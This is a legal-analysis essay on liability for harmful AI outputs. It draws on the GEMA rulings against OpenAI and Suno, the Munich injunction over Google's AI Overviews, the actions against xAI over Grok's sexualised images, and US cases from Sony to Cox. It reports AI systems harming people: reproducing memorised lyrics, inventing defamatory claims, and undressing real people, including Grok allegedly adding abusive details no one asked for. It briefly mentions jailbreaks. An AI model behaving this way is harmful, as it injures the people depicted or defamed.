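Judges in Munich have dealt with the question more directly. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT for the words of a song, then for the chorus and the verses. For some tests they used a customised version of ChatGPT with web search turned off, so the words had to come from the model. They had also told this version that it was an expert who could reproduce all lyrics correctly and in full.

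OpenAI argued that users were responsible because the lyrics would not have appeared without a prompt. The judges rejected this argument on 11 November 2025, and Euronews (2025) quotes a statement in which the court held the companies responsible.

To decide who made a copy, German judges borrow a concept from criminal law, under which the perpetrator is whoever has control over the act. The Munich Regional Court applied it in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, and was responsible for the memorisation. The prompts were simple and supplied none of the words. The court held that a user who types such a prompt merely sets off the copying and does not become the copier.

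OpenAI's argument on this point resembled the reasoning in Cartoon Network v. CSC. Germany's highest civil court had already treated the users of online radio recorders as the makers of their recordings. The Munich judges answered that a model is not a recording device, because the company largely determines the model's content.

German law lets private individuals make some copies for their own use. OpenAI, as a company, could not use that exception, but some of the same copies might have been lawful if its users had made them.

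The judges accepted that a user can take control of an output by "provoking" it, as Meese explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025). They didn't say exactly what counts as provocation, but they evidently thought that the instruction to act as a lyrics expert did not. The case is now before a higher court.

GEMA's second case, against the music generator Suno, tested that boundary with a much longer prompt. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in each song's complete original lyrics, its title and a style such as "70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk". They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and four times for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA said it submitted the outputs that showed the copying most strikingly. Suno objected that GEMA had produced the outputs itself.

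LG München I (2026) sided with GEMA against Suno on 31 July. The dispute was about the music, and the prompts left melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement entirely to the model. The judges distinguished repeating the same prompt, which doesn't steer the result, from changing it step by step to lead the model towards a copy. They made these points while applying American copyright law to Suno's training in the United States, and they classed the outputs as direct infringement under that law, but their ruling doesn't bind American courts.

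Suno also argued that infringing outputs were very rare, if they occurred at all. The judges replied that the ones before them were serious and central to the dispute. One exhibit took 176 attempts to produce, so the evidence is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get a copy, but the judges didn't need to know that to reach their decision.

### Google's own words

Another chamber of the same court ruled on a harmful output that was not copied from an original. People who searched for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 with the German word for "scam" saw an AI Overview, the generated summary Google places above its links. It began with "Yes" and connected the publisher to firms that ran subscription traps. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes the written reasons for the interim injunction of 28 May 2026, which became widely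 known in June.

The judges held that the overview was Google's own content because it answered the query in its own words and under its own headings. More importantly, it made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The first source cited in both versions was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages for statements those owners never made. The judges thought the publishers would have had no adequate remedy if Google had only been required to remove obvious violations after a complaint, as search engines are.

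German courts had ruled that search engines have no general duty to check pages, because the internet would be unusable without search. The Munich judges accepted this for links but not for overviews, because people can use the internet without them. They also pointed out that Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. Google argued that users know they should check AI answers. The judges replied that a self-contained answer gives readers little reason to check it, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check its answers.

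The searchers had asked a leading question, much like the prompt about Brian Lee's crimes. But they had not asserted anything, and the accusation appeared in the answer.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) links the Munich case to rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and concludes that any company that places a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. This goes further than the rulings do. The Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle, and the claimant lost because the summary turned out not to be false. The Hamm ruling may still go to the Federal Court of Justice, and Google planned to appeal the Munich ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). The Munich judges also did not decide whether Google must act before anyone complains, because the publishers had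 complained on 2 February and a similar summary was still appearing eight days later.

A final ruling along these lines would make even a low rate of harmful outputs expensive. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. His estimate assumes that every search produces an overview, and most mistakes hurt nobody. But each harmful mistake would be Google's own statement, and Google could not point to a website that said it first.

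### Orders against xAI

In its judgment of 26 March 2026, the Amsterdam District Court (2026) did not need to decide who makes Grok's pictures in order to act against xAI. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, had asked for an urgent order against xAI and two X companies. The defendants argued that the user generates the picture and "uses Grok as a tool". The court held that this did not prevent an order, because a court can order a company to prevent harm whether or not the company is liable for it. xAI was the right party to receive the order because it controls what Grok's image generator can do.

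The ban on undressing people in photographs rests on European data-protection law, since an altered photograph of a real person uses that person's data without consent. That reasoning doesn't apply to sexual images of invented children, so the judge relied on Dutch tort law for those.

xAI may not generate or distribute images that undress residents of the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and X may not offer Grok while xAI is in breach. Each company that disobeys owes €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, so a breach would reach the limit after 100 days. Offlimits (2026) maintains that the order works worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where people live.

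The companies' own statements weakened their defence. Their lawyers wrote on 6 March that they categorically rejected any suggestion that Grok could still make such images, but on 9 March Offlimits used it to make a video of a real man undressing. The companies also told the judge that a guarantee of 100% compliance was technically impossible. If so, the order is very demanding, because it requires a failure rate of zero rather than reasonable care. The fine is also charged per day, so one forbidden picture costs the companies as much as a thousand made on the same date.

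The Labour MP Jess Asato is suing xAI in London for damages and a court order. Users began asking Grok for sexualized pictures of her in January, after she had spoken out against the practice. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* reports that she is suing for misuse of private information and breaches of British data-protection law. In the data-protection claim, she treats xAI as the "controller" of her data, the party that decides why and how to use it. That role does not depend on who typed the prompt. She relies on provisions that cover lawful use, sensitive data, the right to object and protection by design.

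Her lawyers allege that Grok's system prompt told the model it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". They also describe a video, made from a television interview, that shows a group of men assaulting her. According to the claim, it contains details that no user requested, such as her clothes being pulled up. If she can prove this from the logs, xAI will struggle to attribute those details to the user. She also wants xAI to delete every copy and permanently stop Grok from generating images of her or training on her data. xAI had not filed a defence when JURIST reported the claim.

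### What the user brings

xAI's argument about tools deserves a fuller answer than the Amsterdam judge needed to give. The person who asked Grok to put Julie Yukari in a bikini supplied her photograph, her identity and the instruction. The model supplied an invented body, which would have been harmless on an invented woman. Nearly everything that made the picture wrong came from the user. Under the Munich judges' own reasoning, control may well have passed to the user.

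A human illustrator who took the same commission would still have made the picture, and would share the blame with the client. This comparison counts against xAI, because the picture is the same and only the automation differs. But courts in the volitional-conduct cases treat automation as decisive, since a machine doesn't consider each request. Models, unlike photocopiers, can refuse requests, which is a strong reason to expect the provider to prevent the harm but a weaker reason to say that the provider made the picture.

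Users may also be responsible for what happens after the output appears. In American defamation law, a false statement can be defamatory only once it reaches someone other than its victim. Henderson and colleagues note that a person who looks up their own name and reads a lie has not been defamed. Arve Hjalmar Holmen would therefore have had no American defamation claim while he was the only person who had read the murder story. A false answer does little damage if the user recognises and deletes it, but much more if the user forwards it. A disclaimer may even increase the user's liability for forwarding the answer, because it warns that the answer may be false.

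The defence that an output is only a private draft is much weaker for intimate pictures. Since February 2026, making a nonconsensual intimate image has been an offence in Britain, even if nobody else sees it. Grok's pictures on X were also public from the start.

Henderson and colleagues imagine a user who finds an elaborate jailbreak, gives the model a script of abuse and connects it to social media to bully people. They think holding the user liable makes more sense the more the user has altered the system, although victims could still argue that the provider took too few precautions.

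### How much the prompt contains

The rulings suggest that the less the prompt contains, the more the output is attributable to the provider. The Suno case shows that prompt length is a poor measure. Attribution depends on whether the user supplied the part that makes the output unlawful.

| Case | What the user supplied | What the service added | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon Network v. CSC | Choice of programme, command to record | Recording equipment, range of channels | The customer |
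| GEMA v. OpenAI | Song title and a question | The lyrics | OpenAI |
| GEMA v. Suno | Lyrics, title and style | The music | Suno |
| Google AI Overviews | A name and a suspicion | The false connection | Google |
| Offlimits v. xAI | A photograph and instructions | The altered body | Left open |

Whether the user requested a harmful output is a separate question from whether the user made it. GEMA's lawyers asked for lyrics, but the output was still OpenAI's because the lawyers hadn't supplied the text. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would be the copier if a reader asked ChatGPT for a newspaper article by its title, but the reader would be the copier if they pasted in the article and asked the model to repeat it.

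Many prompts fall between those two, and some outputs have more than one maker. In Asato's video, the user may be responsible for the choice of victim and xAI for the details the user didn't ask for. The undressed photographs are the hardest case for direct liability, because the user supplied both the person and the idea. A plaintiff who sues the provider over one of these photographs may have to show that the provider is liable for its part in the user's wrongdoing.

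## How do the two copyright tests work?

American courts use two tests to decide when the supplier of a tool is liable for copyright infringement by its customers. Under the test of *substantial non-infringing use*, selling a product with significant lawful uses is not in itself contributory infringement. Under the test of *inducement*, the supplier of such a product is still liable if it promotes the unlawful uses. Since Cox v. Sony in 2026, a supplier can be contributorily liable for copyright infringement only under one of these tests. Both tests come from disputes over home copying in which the judges had figures on how people used the product. In both cases, the Supreme Court declined to say what percentage of misuse would be too much.

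### The Betamax

In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. They claimed that Betamax owners infringed their copyrights by taping programmes off the air, and that Sony was responsible because it had sold the machines. They sought nothing from the owners, and the one owner they named as a defendant, William Griffiths, was a client of their law firm. He testified that he would have erased his Universal recordings if the studios' lawyers had not asked him to keep them. His tapes, like the prompts behind Exhibit J, were therefore poor evidence of what ordinary users did.

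Both sides also surveyed several hundred owners of the machine and found that they mainly used it for *time-shifting*, which means recording a programme, watching it once later and then erasing it. In the studios' own survey, 75.4% of owners used their machines this way at least half the time. Sony added evidence that many copyright owners did not mind home taping. Sport made up 7.3% of all recording, and the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues did not object to it being taped. A public television station in Los Angeles permitted some home taping of 62 of its 107 programmes, according to its published guide.

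An appeals court ruled for the studios, reasoning that people bought the machines mainly to copy television and that virtually all television was under copyright. In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision five to four.

The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so the justices borrowed a rule from patent law. Under that rule, a company contributes to infringement if it knowingly sells a part that has no use except in someone else's patented machine. It is not liable for selling a *staple article of commerce*, an ordinary product with substantial other uses, even if some buyers use it to infringe. Otherwise a patent holder could block sales of a product the patent doesn't cover, even to buyers with lawful uses. Universal and Disney together owned well below 10% of television programming,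 but a victory would have let them block sales of video recorders in the same way.

The Court held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if people widely use it for legitimate purposes. It then relaxed that condition, saying that the product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Under this test, a court considers what people can do with a product, including lawful uses that are not yet common. How often people misuse it is a separate question that the justices did not have to answer. They also did not say how much lawful use is enough, because time-shifting plainly was. Many copyright owners permitted it, and where they did not, the Court considered it fair use, an exception to copyright.

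Later events supported this approach. Judge Richard Posner pointed out in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003) that people came to use video recorders mainly to watch films they had bought or rented, which opened an enormous market for the studios. A court that had judged the machine by how people used it in the 1970s would have missed this market.

### Grokster

Napster, a music-swapping service that began in the late 1990s, ran a central index that listed which users had which songs. In 2001 a federal appeals court in California found Napster probably liable, because it could identify infringing files and remove them from the index. Grokster and StreamCast then gave away software that let people search one another's computers directly. With no central index, the companies did not know which files people copied or when.

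MGM and other copyright holders sued. Their statistician found that nearly 90% of the files available on the network Grokster used were copyrighted. People had downloaded the two companies' software well over 100 million times and shared billions of files a month. The same appeals court still ruled for the companies because it read the Sony decision to mean that the supplier of a product with substantial lawful uses is liable only if it knows of specific infringements and fails to act on that knowledge.

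The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005). Justice David Souter explained that the Sony rule only stops courts from presuming bad intent from a product's design and sale. Courts can still consider other evidence of intent, whatever lawful uses the product has. The Court held that a supplier is liable for the resulting infringement if it distributes a product with the object of promoting infringing use, "as shown by clear expression or other affirmative steps". The users must also have actually infringed, which nobody seriously doubted in this case.

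The Court pointed to three kinds of evidence of the companies' purpose. One was their pursuit of former Napster users. StreamCast released a Napster-compatible program to attract them, and drafted an advertisement asking where the users went "when the lights went off at Napster". Its chief technology officer said the goal was to get sued, because that was the best way to get in the news. Grokster put codes in its website so that people searching for Napster would find it. There was no proof that StreamCast had published its advertisements, but the Court considered the drafts good evidence of what the company wanted.

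Another piece of evidence was that neither company had tried to develop a filter or any other way to reduce infringement. StreamCast had even turned down an offer of help with monitoring, and blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of trying to monitor its network. The appeals court had considered the lack of such measures irrelevant because the companies had no duty to police their users. The Supreme Court thought it reinforced the other evidence that they intended to induce infringement. But the Court added in footnote 12 that, without such other evidence, a supplier of a product with substantial lawful uses is not liable merely for failing to prevent infringement. Otherwise a plaintiff could get around the Sony rule by pointing to a safeguard that the supplier had left out.

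The last kind of evidence was the companies' income. They sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing. The Court said this evidence alone would not have justified inferring unlawful intent. That limit is sensible, since most free online services earn money the same way.

Both companies had also helped users who asked how to play copyrighted films they had downloaded, and the Court treated those replies as encouragement. The Court distinguished them from ordinary technical support and product updates, which do not by themselves make a supplier liable. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough on its own either.

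### Is 10% lawful use enough?

MGM had asked the Court to quantify the Sony rule, so that a product used "principally" for infringement would lose its protection. The Court declined because it could decide the appeal on inducement alone. But six justices addressed the question in two concurring opinions, three on each side. John Paul Stevens, who had written the Sony opinion, and Sandra Day O'Connor, who had joined it, sided with Stephen Breyer. William Rehnquist, who had dissented in Sony, and Anthony Kennedy sided with Ruth Bader Ginsburg.

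Breyer thought that Grokster's software passed the Sony test. He calculated that about 9% of Betamax recordings were of programmes whose owners had testified that they did not object. MGM's expert had classed 75% of the files on Grokster's network as infringing and another 15% as probably infringing, which left about 10%. Breyer reasoned that this share was substantial if 9% had been substantial in 1984. He accepted that 10% might be too little if it could never grow, but he expected lawful sharing of files such as free e-books, public-domain films and authorised music to increase. On his reading, a supplier that does not induce infringement is liable only if people will use its product almost exclusively to infringe.

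Ginsburg found no such rule in the Sony opinion. She also considered the evidence of lawful use mostly anecdotal. A film archivist had declared that he welcomed people sharing his films through Grokster, but when lawyers questioned him, he said he had no understanding of what Grokster was. She argued that even a large number of lawful copies might not amount to substantial use if it was tiny compared with the total. She also thought the lower courts had not clearly distinguished uses of the two companies' software from uses of file-sharing technology in general.

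The 9% and 10% figures are less comparable than they look. Breyer's figure for Sony is a share of the recordings people made, while the one for Grokster is a share of the files on offer. Nobody knew how often people downloaded each file, but hit songs were probably much more popular than public-domain texts, so the lawful share of downloads was probably below 10%. The remaining 10% of files weren't known to be lawful, because MGM's expert had said only that there was too little information to classify them. The 9% figure leaves out the unauthorised time-shifting that the Court had found to be fair use. With that included, most Betamax recording was probably lawful.

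| Case | What the figure measures | Share not shown to infringe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony (1984) | Recordings made | About 9% authorised, plus all the fair use | Not liable |
| Napster (2001) | Files on offer | 13% | Probably liable |
| Aimster (2003) | Uses proved in court | None | Probably liable |
| Grokster (2005) | Files on offer | About 10% | Sent back to the lower courts, with strong evidence of inducement |

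Breyer is right that the Court in Sony treated authorised taping as sufficient by itself. But the justices also considered the fair-use finding, so their opinion is weak guidance when only a tenth of a product's use is lawful.

Breyer's argument from predictability is more convincing. An inventor can usually tell in advance whether a product has real lawful uses, but cannot predict how a court will weigh the future percentages of lawful and infringing use. Damages can reach $30,000 for each work infringed, even when the infringement is not deliberate, so a wrong guess could ruin a small company. He also argued that judges are badly placed to settle technical disputes. MGM said that filtering Grokster's network would be easy, while several apparently disinterested computer scientists said it would not. But under such a clear rule, some suppliers escape liability for harm they could have prevented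 cheaply.

### Posner's cost-benefit test

Two years before Grokster, Posner proposed that courts weigh those costs. Aimster was a file-swapping service that worked through instant-messaging programs such as AOL's. Posner rejected the record companies' argument that a service provider is liable if it knows people are using its service to infringe. He also rejected Aimster's argument that it was not liable as long as its system *could* have lawful uses.

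Posner compared the Betamax to a shop that sells slinky dresses, and Aimster to a massage parlour whose staff sell only sex. The shop isn't guilty of aiding prostitution, even if it knows that some customers are prostitutes, because it contributes little to the trade and prosecuting such shops would do more harm than good. The parlour's owner is guilty, even though the staff are capable of giving massages. Posner himself listed five possible lawful uses of Aimster, such as swapping songs by new bands that wanted publicity, but the company had not shown that anyone had ever used it lawfully.

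Posner held that when a product has both infringing and noninfringing uses, a court needs some estimate of how large each is before it can find contributory infringement. If the infringing uses of a file-sharing service are substantial, the provider must also show, to avoid liability, that eliminating or greatly reducing them would have been disproportionately costly. Aimster could not show this because it had encrypted its users' exchanges without proving that the encryption added important value. Posner also rejected the company's resulting ignorance as a defense, because copyright law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

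This is the only one of the three readings in which the cost of safeguards matters directly. It would distinguish between the invented services B and C, which had the same rate of harmful outputs even though one refused nine in ten harmful requests and the other refused none. But it is hard to reconcile with footnote 12, because it can make a provider liable for failing to filter with no other evidence of a bad purpose. Posner still favoured such weighing after Grokster. In a blog post quoted in Scrivener's Error's *Grokster Coda* (2005), he said a trial would be a chance to consider the copyright owners' lost revenue as part of a comparison.

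### A general-purpose model under the Sony test

A general-purpose model passes the Sony test almost regardless of how often it does harm. People use ChatGPT to draft letters, debug code and plan holidays, and those uses are lawful and commercially significant. The 24 copied articles in 20 million conversations are therefore irrelevant to this test, and OpenAI would still pass if ChatGPT copied an article in one of every ten conversations.

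Safeguards don't matter either, so service C passes as easily as service B. Grok also passes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate classed 65% of its pictures as sexualized, but even if all of those had been unlawful, the remaining 35% would be well above the share that Breyer considered sufficient, without counting any text answers. As the digital-rights group EFF summarises the rule, the public keeps a technology's lawful uses even if many or most of its users infringe.

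A provider might still fail if a court defined the product narrowly. An app that only undresses the person in an uploaded photograph has very few lawful uses, because hardly anyone needs it for pictures of themselves. It resembles the television descrambler, which Breyer gave as an example of a product the Sony rule does not protect. Grok's photo editor can also change a background or restore an old print, so it would pass on its own. Its "Spicy" mode would probably pass too, since it can make adult images of invented people. Musk says Grok should allow such images, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

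The Sony rule protects providers less securely when the output copies something in the training data. In 1911 the Supreme Court held a company liable for selling an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben Hur* to distributors who arranged public showings. The studios relied on that case against Sony, but the Court replied that the film company had supplied the work itself, while Sony supplied only a machine and the studios broadcast the works. A model that prints a memorised song lyric also supplies the work, whereas one that edits a user's photograph is closer to Sony's Betamax recorder, because the user brings the original. So the Sony rule, although it comes from copyright law, may fit some image-abuse cases better than the lyrics and newspaper cases.

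### What would count as inducement by a provider?

Since nearly all general-purpose models pass the Sony test, a plaintiff claiming contributory copyright infringement will usually have to prove inducement. The clearest evidence would be an advertisement for the unlawful use, such as one promoting a chatbot as a way to read newspapers without paying. Advertising a powerful tool in general terms would not be enough. Sony had urged its customers to "build a library" of recordings, and the justices did not count this against the company because some libraries would be lawful.

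Sample prompts could have the same effect as an advertisement. Aimster's tutorial explained file sharing using only copyrighted songs as examples, and Posner called it the invitation to infringement that was missing in the Sony case. A company whose image generator suggested drawing a famous cartoon character would be in a similar position if it had no licence from the studio. Suggesting a castle would not create this problem, even if a user then asked for Disney's castle.

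A feature's name matters if its intended audience would take it as an offer of the unlawful use. Grokster called one of its programs Swaptor, and the Court thought that people who had used Napster would understand what it offered. An executive's public posts can also be evidence of a company's purpose, since StreamCast's internal e-mails and unpublished drafts could be, but only if the posts concern the unlawful use and not just the product. Most of the argument is likely to be about this condition.

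It is harder to say whether a model's own answers count as inducement. Grokster and StreamCast encouraged infringement by helping users who asked about copied films, and a model that reproduces a chapter on request helps much more. But inducement requires a purpose of promoting infringement, and an automatic answer is weak evidence of what anyone at the company intended. The system prompt would be better evidence because employees write it. An instruction to ignore copyright would be strong evidence of that purpose, but telling the model to be as helpful as possible would prove little.

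### Grok as a worked example

Inducement is a copyright test, and most of the people suing over Grok's pictures rely on other laws. It would apply directly only if someone sued over the copyright in an altered photograph, which the photographer usually owns. Extending the test to the wider harm would mean asking whether xAI set out to promote making sexual images of real people without their consent, instead of whether it set out to promote copyright infringement.

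Grok's "Spicy" mode is the closest parallel to the pursuit of Napster's former users. In August 2025, months before the flood of images, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) requested an investigation and quoted a journalist's report that Google's and OpenAI's video generators, unlike Grok, had safeguards. The parallel is imperfect because Napster's former users wanted files that were overwhelmingly infringing, while people can want sexual images without wanting images of a real person who objects. The mode's name shows that xAI was seeking customers for adult material, most of which is lawful.

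Musk's own posts are closer to the unlawful use. The news report *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* describes his picture of himself in a bikini as promoting the undressing feature. The post did not depict anything wrongful, because he had agreed to the picture, but it demonstrated the technique to a very large audience. In Grokster, the Court cited older patent cases in which demonstrations of an infringing use supported liability. The parallel would be exact if Musk had demonstrated the technique on a stranger. His image of a woman's undressed body on a rocket comes closer if the woman was real and had not agreed.

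Musk also responded to the broader controversy with laughing and fire emojis, according to *Grok is undressing children*, and was still celebrating Grok on 7 and 8 January, when xAI almost certainly knew about the abuse. Knowledge does not establish inducement, but it makes it less plausible that the continued promotion was innocent, since users were undressing strangers in public at the time. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) blames Musk even though users requested the images.

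xAI's best reply is that Musk and X threatened users who made illegal content, and that the company's rules prohibited abuse. A written warning counts for something. Sony's instruction booklet had told buyers that unauthorised recording might be illegal, and the justices mentioned it. But Grokster also appears to have sent users warning e-mails after copyright holders complained, and these did not save it, since it never blocked anyone. xAI can say that it eventually did more than that. Still, Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026) noted that Musk and X's safety team were warning users while also touting Grok's abilities and record traffic on X.

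The evidence on filtering is better for xAI than it was for Grokster. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to make nude images, although it complied with requests to put people in revealing clothes. A company that wanted its users to make nude pictures of strangers would have had little reason to block them. The refusals do not help xAI much with the bikini pictures, where there was no such safeguard. Under footnote 12, the lack of a safeguard cannot establish inducement without other evidence, but there is other evidence in this case.

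X earns money from advertising and subscriptions, so it stood to gain from the traffic, and for several days it offered the feature only to paying subscribers. Under Grokster, such income is supporting evidence at most. Actual misuse is the easiest element to prove. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported one researcher's finding that @Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour during one 24-hour period. Not all were unlawful, but some very probably were.

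On the public evidence, plaintiffs could make a serious argument that xAI induced the bikini pictures of real people, though they would probably need more to win. Their argument that it induced sexual images of children is much weaker, because none of Musk's known posts encouraged them. Plaintiffs have nothing like StreamCast's internal messages. If xAI's staff wrote that people would use the editing button to undress strangers and that this would be good for traffic, the case would look very much like Grokster. If staff worried about abuse but underestimated it, that would suggest negligence instead. The alleged system prompts fall between inducement and negligence. They are affirmative instructions rather than missing filters, but they may have had innocent purposes.

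### Does the Sony rule fit a service that answers each request?

Sony's only contact with Betamax owners came when it sold them the machine. It could not see what they recorded afterward or stop them. The objection to applying the Sony rule to a hosted model is that the model's provider takes part in every use.

The Sony opinion gives this objection some support. The Court distinguished Sony from defendants who had an ongoing relationship with the infringer and were in a position to control the infringement. In a footnote on trademark law, it also observed that Sony did not supply its product to identified people it knew were repeatedly infringing. A hosted provider may well be doing that if its own systems have flagged an account. Judge Sidney Stein relied on the ongoing relationship in April 2025, before the Cox ruling, when he refused to dismiss The New York Times's contributory claims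 against OpenAI and Microsoft.

The reason for the rule also seems weaker here. Sony could not separate the lawful recordings from the unlawful ones, so a ruling against it threatened everyone's use of the machine. A provider that hosts its model can block one kind of request and still allow others. The Supreme Court had said that a copyright holder could not win a contributory claim against the seller of copying equipment unless the holder represented virtually all copyright holders or the remedy affected only the holder's own works. The Times could ask for a filter that stops ChatGPT from reproducing its articles, which would affect only its own works and let everyone keep using the chatbot.

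*Vicarious liability*, a separate doctrine, already applies to some of these cases. It covers someone who profits from another person's infringement and has the right to stop it but doesn't. The standard example is a dance-hall owner whose hired bands play songs without permission. The owner can tell the band to stop, much as a provider can suspend an account. But the doctrine requires a direct financial benefit from the infringement, and it may be hard to prove that people subscribe to a chatbot because it will copy protected work for them.

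In Aimster, the record companies raised a version of the objection, arguing that the Sony rule should protect products and not services. Posner agreed that a service's ability to prevent infringement is relevant, but he refused to make it decisive because a duty to police users could end useful services. If infringement were very costly to detect, the provider might be unable to estimate its liability and might shut the service down. His example was AOL's instant messaging, which people sometimes used to send copyrighted files. AOL's parent company also owned two of the record labels that were suing, so the rule those labels wanted could have ended their sister company's product.

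The same worry applies to models. No company has a list of every copyrighted work, and a photograph rarely reveals whether the person in it consented. A provider that had to prevent every copy and every abusive picture would probably refuse many lawful requests, such as quoting a book or editing a family photograph. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), a post published by Columbia University shortly before the Cox ruling, acknowledges this difficulty but emphasises that AI companies can monitor and filter far more than internet providers can. It warns that holding companies liable regardless of what they knew would unduly burden innovation, but that requiring actual knowledge would encourage them to ignore obvious risks.

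The reply is a convincing argument against a duty to prevent all misuse, but a much weaker one against a duty to take cheap precautions. OpenAI already checks ChatGPT's answers against passages its models tend to repeat. Grok could have refused requests that said the person in the photograph objected, as its rivals did in the Reuters test. Neither precaution requires a provider to know every copyrighted work or investigate every photograph. Posner's test would account for this difference, because a provider could defend itself by showing that a safeguard was disproportionately expensive. Breyer's worry about judges' technical competence remains, but judges would have better evidence about a hosted service than they had in Grokster, because the provider can test a safeguard on real requests and count how many lawful ones it blocks.

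If liability depended on control, a developer that publishes a model's weights would face less liability than a provider that hosts its model, because the developer, like Sony after a sale, has little control over how people use the product. That is fair to the developer, but it would give companies a reason to release models in the form that makes misuse hardest to stop.

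## What did the Cox ruling change for AI companies?

Before 2026, American copyright holders could prove contributory liability in another way besides the two tests, by showing that a company knew about an infringement and "materially contributed" to it. A federal appeals court in New York stated this rule in 1971, and courts used it for more than 50 years (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). It suited claims against AI companies well, because a provider that hosts its model can find out what its users are doing. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court all but abolished the rule in a case that did not involve AI.

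### 163,148 notices

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other record companies hired the firm MarkMonitor to detect illegal copying of their songs and trace it to particular internet addresses. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. According to the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Cox said it warned a subscriber after the second notice, suspended service after further notices, and considered closing the account after 13.

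Cox closed 32 accounts for infringement in that period, about one for every 5,000 notices, while closing hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. The record companies pointed to statements in which Cox employees complained about the notices and preferred to protect revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it. Both figures could be right, because most subscribers may stop after a warning, and the lawsuit was about those who didn't.

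A jury found Cox liable for wilfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 a work. An appeals court upheld the finding of contributory infringement but rejected the one of vicarious liability and ordered a new calculation of damages. All nine Supreme Court justices then agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable.

### Intent and the two ways to prove it

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. A copyright holder can show that intent only by proving that the company induced infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Inducement means that the company "actively encourages infringement through specific acts", and a tailored service is one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither, and knowing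 that particular subscribers infringed and doing too little about it was not enough to make it liable.

Thomas's reasoning has little to do with internet access. The Copyright Act has no express rule on contributory liability, as the Court had noted in the Sony case, and he was unwilling to extend that liability beyond the Court's earlier decisions. He stated the rule for any "provider of a service" and did not make it depend on control. The opinion does mention that internet providers know little about what subscribers do and cannot directly control it. Lawyers suing an AI company could stress that a hosted model is different, but the rule as Thomas stated it gives that argument little support.

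The decision also seems to rule out Posner's cost-benefit test, because Thomas repeated from Grokster's footnote 12 that failing to prevent infringement is not enough by itself for liability. He did not decide whether 10% lawful use is substantial, because the lawful share of internet use is far higher.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting plaintiffs to two routes. She pointed out that the Court in Grokster had left room for other rules from the common law, the law judges develop through their decisions. She would have kept *aiding and abetting*, which makes someone liable for helping a wrongdoer while intending the wrong to succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intent from knowledge. For example, a man who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone, may be liable even if he did not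 want anyone shot.

Cox avoided liability under this test because MarkMonitor's notices identified an internet connection, not a person. The infringer might have been anyone in a household, a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, or one of thousands of customers of a smaller provider that bought access from Cox.

A company that hosts a chatbot would find it much harder to claim that it didn't know what its users were doing. It holds the prompt and the answer, and usually knows which account they belong to. Suppose a provider's own systems have flagged an account that asked for fifty newspaper articles and got them. The provider then knows far more about the fifty-first request than Cox knew about any download. Under Sotomayor's test, a jury might infer that the provider intended to help with the copying, though she also said that mere indifference is not enough. Under Thomas's test, the flagged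 account makes no difference unless the company encouraged the copying. For AI, this is probably the most important disagreement between the two opinions, and seven justices took Thomas's side.

### Claims against OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Midjourney

Meta and NVIDIA cited the ruling in their AI cases within days, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta, NVIDIA already cite Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications* (2026). In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicted that copyright owners would generally find it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement.

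After Cox, OpenAI asked Judge Stein for judgment on the news publishers' claims that it had materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users, and the publishers agreed to drop them. In two August 2026 rulings, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, he dismissed the claims against both OpenAI and Microsoft "with prejudice", which means that the publishers cannot bring them again.

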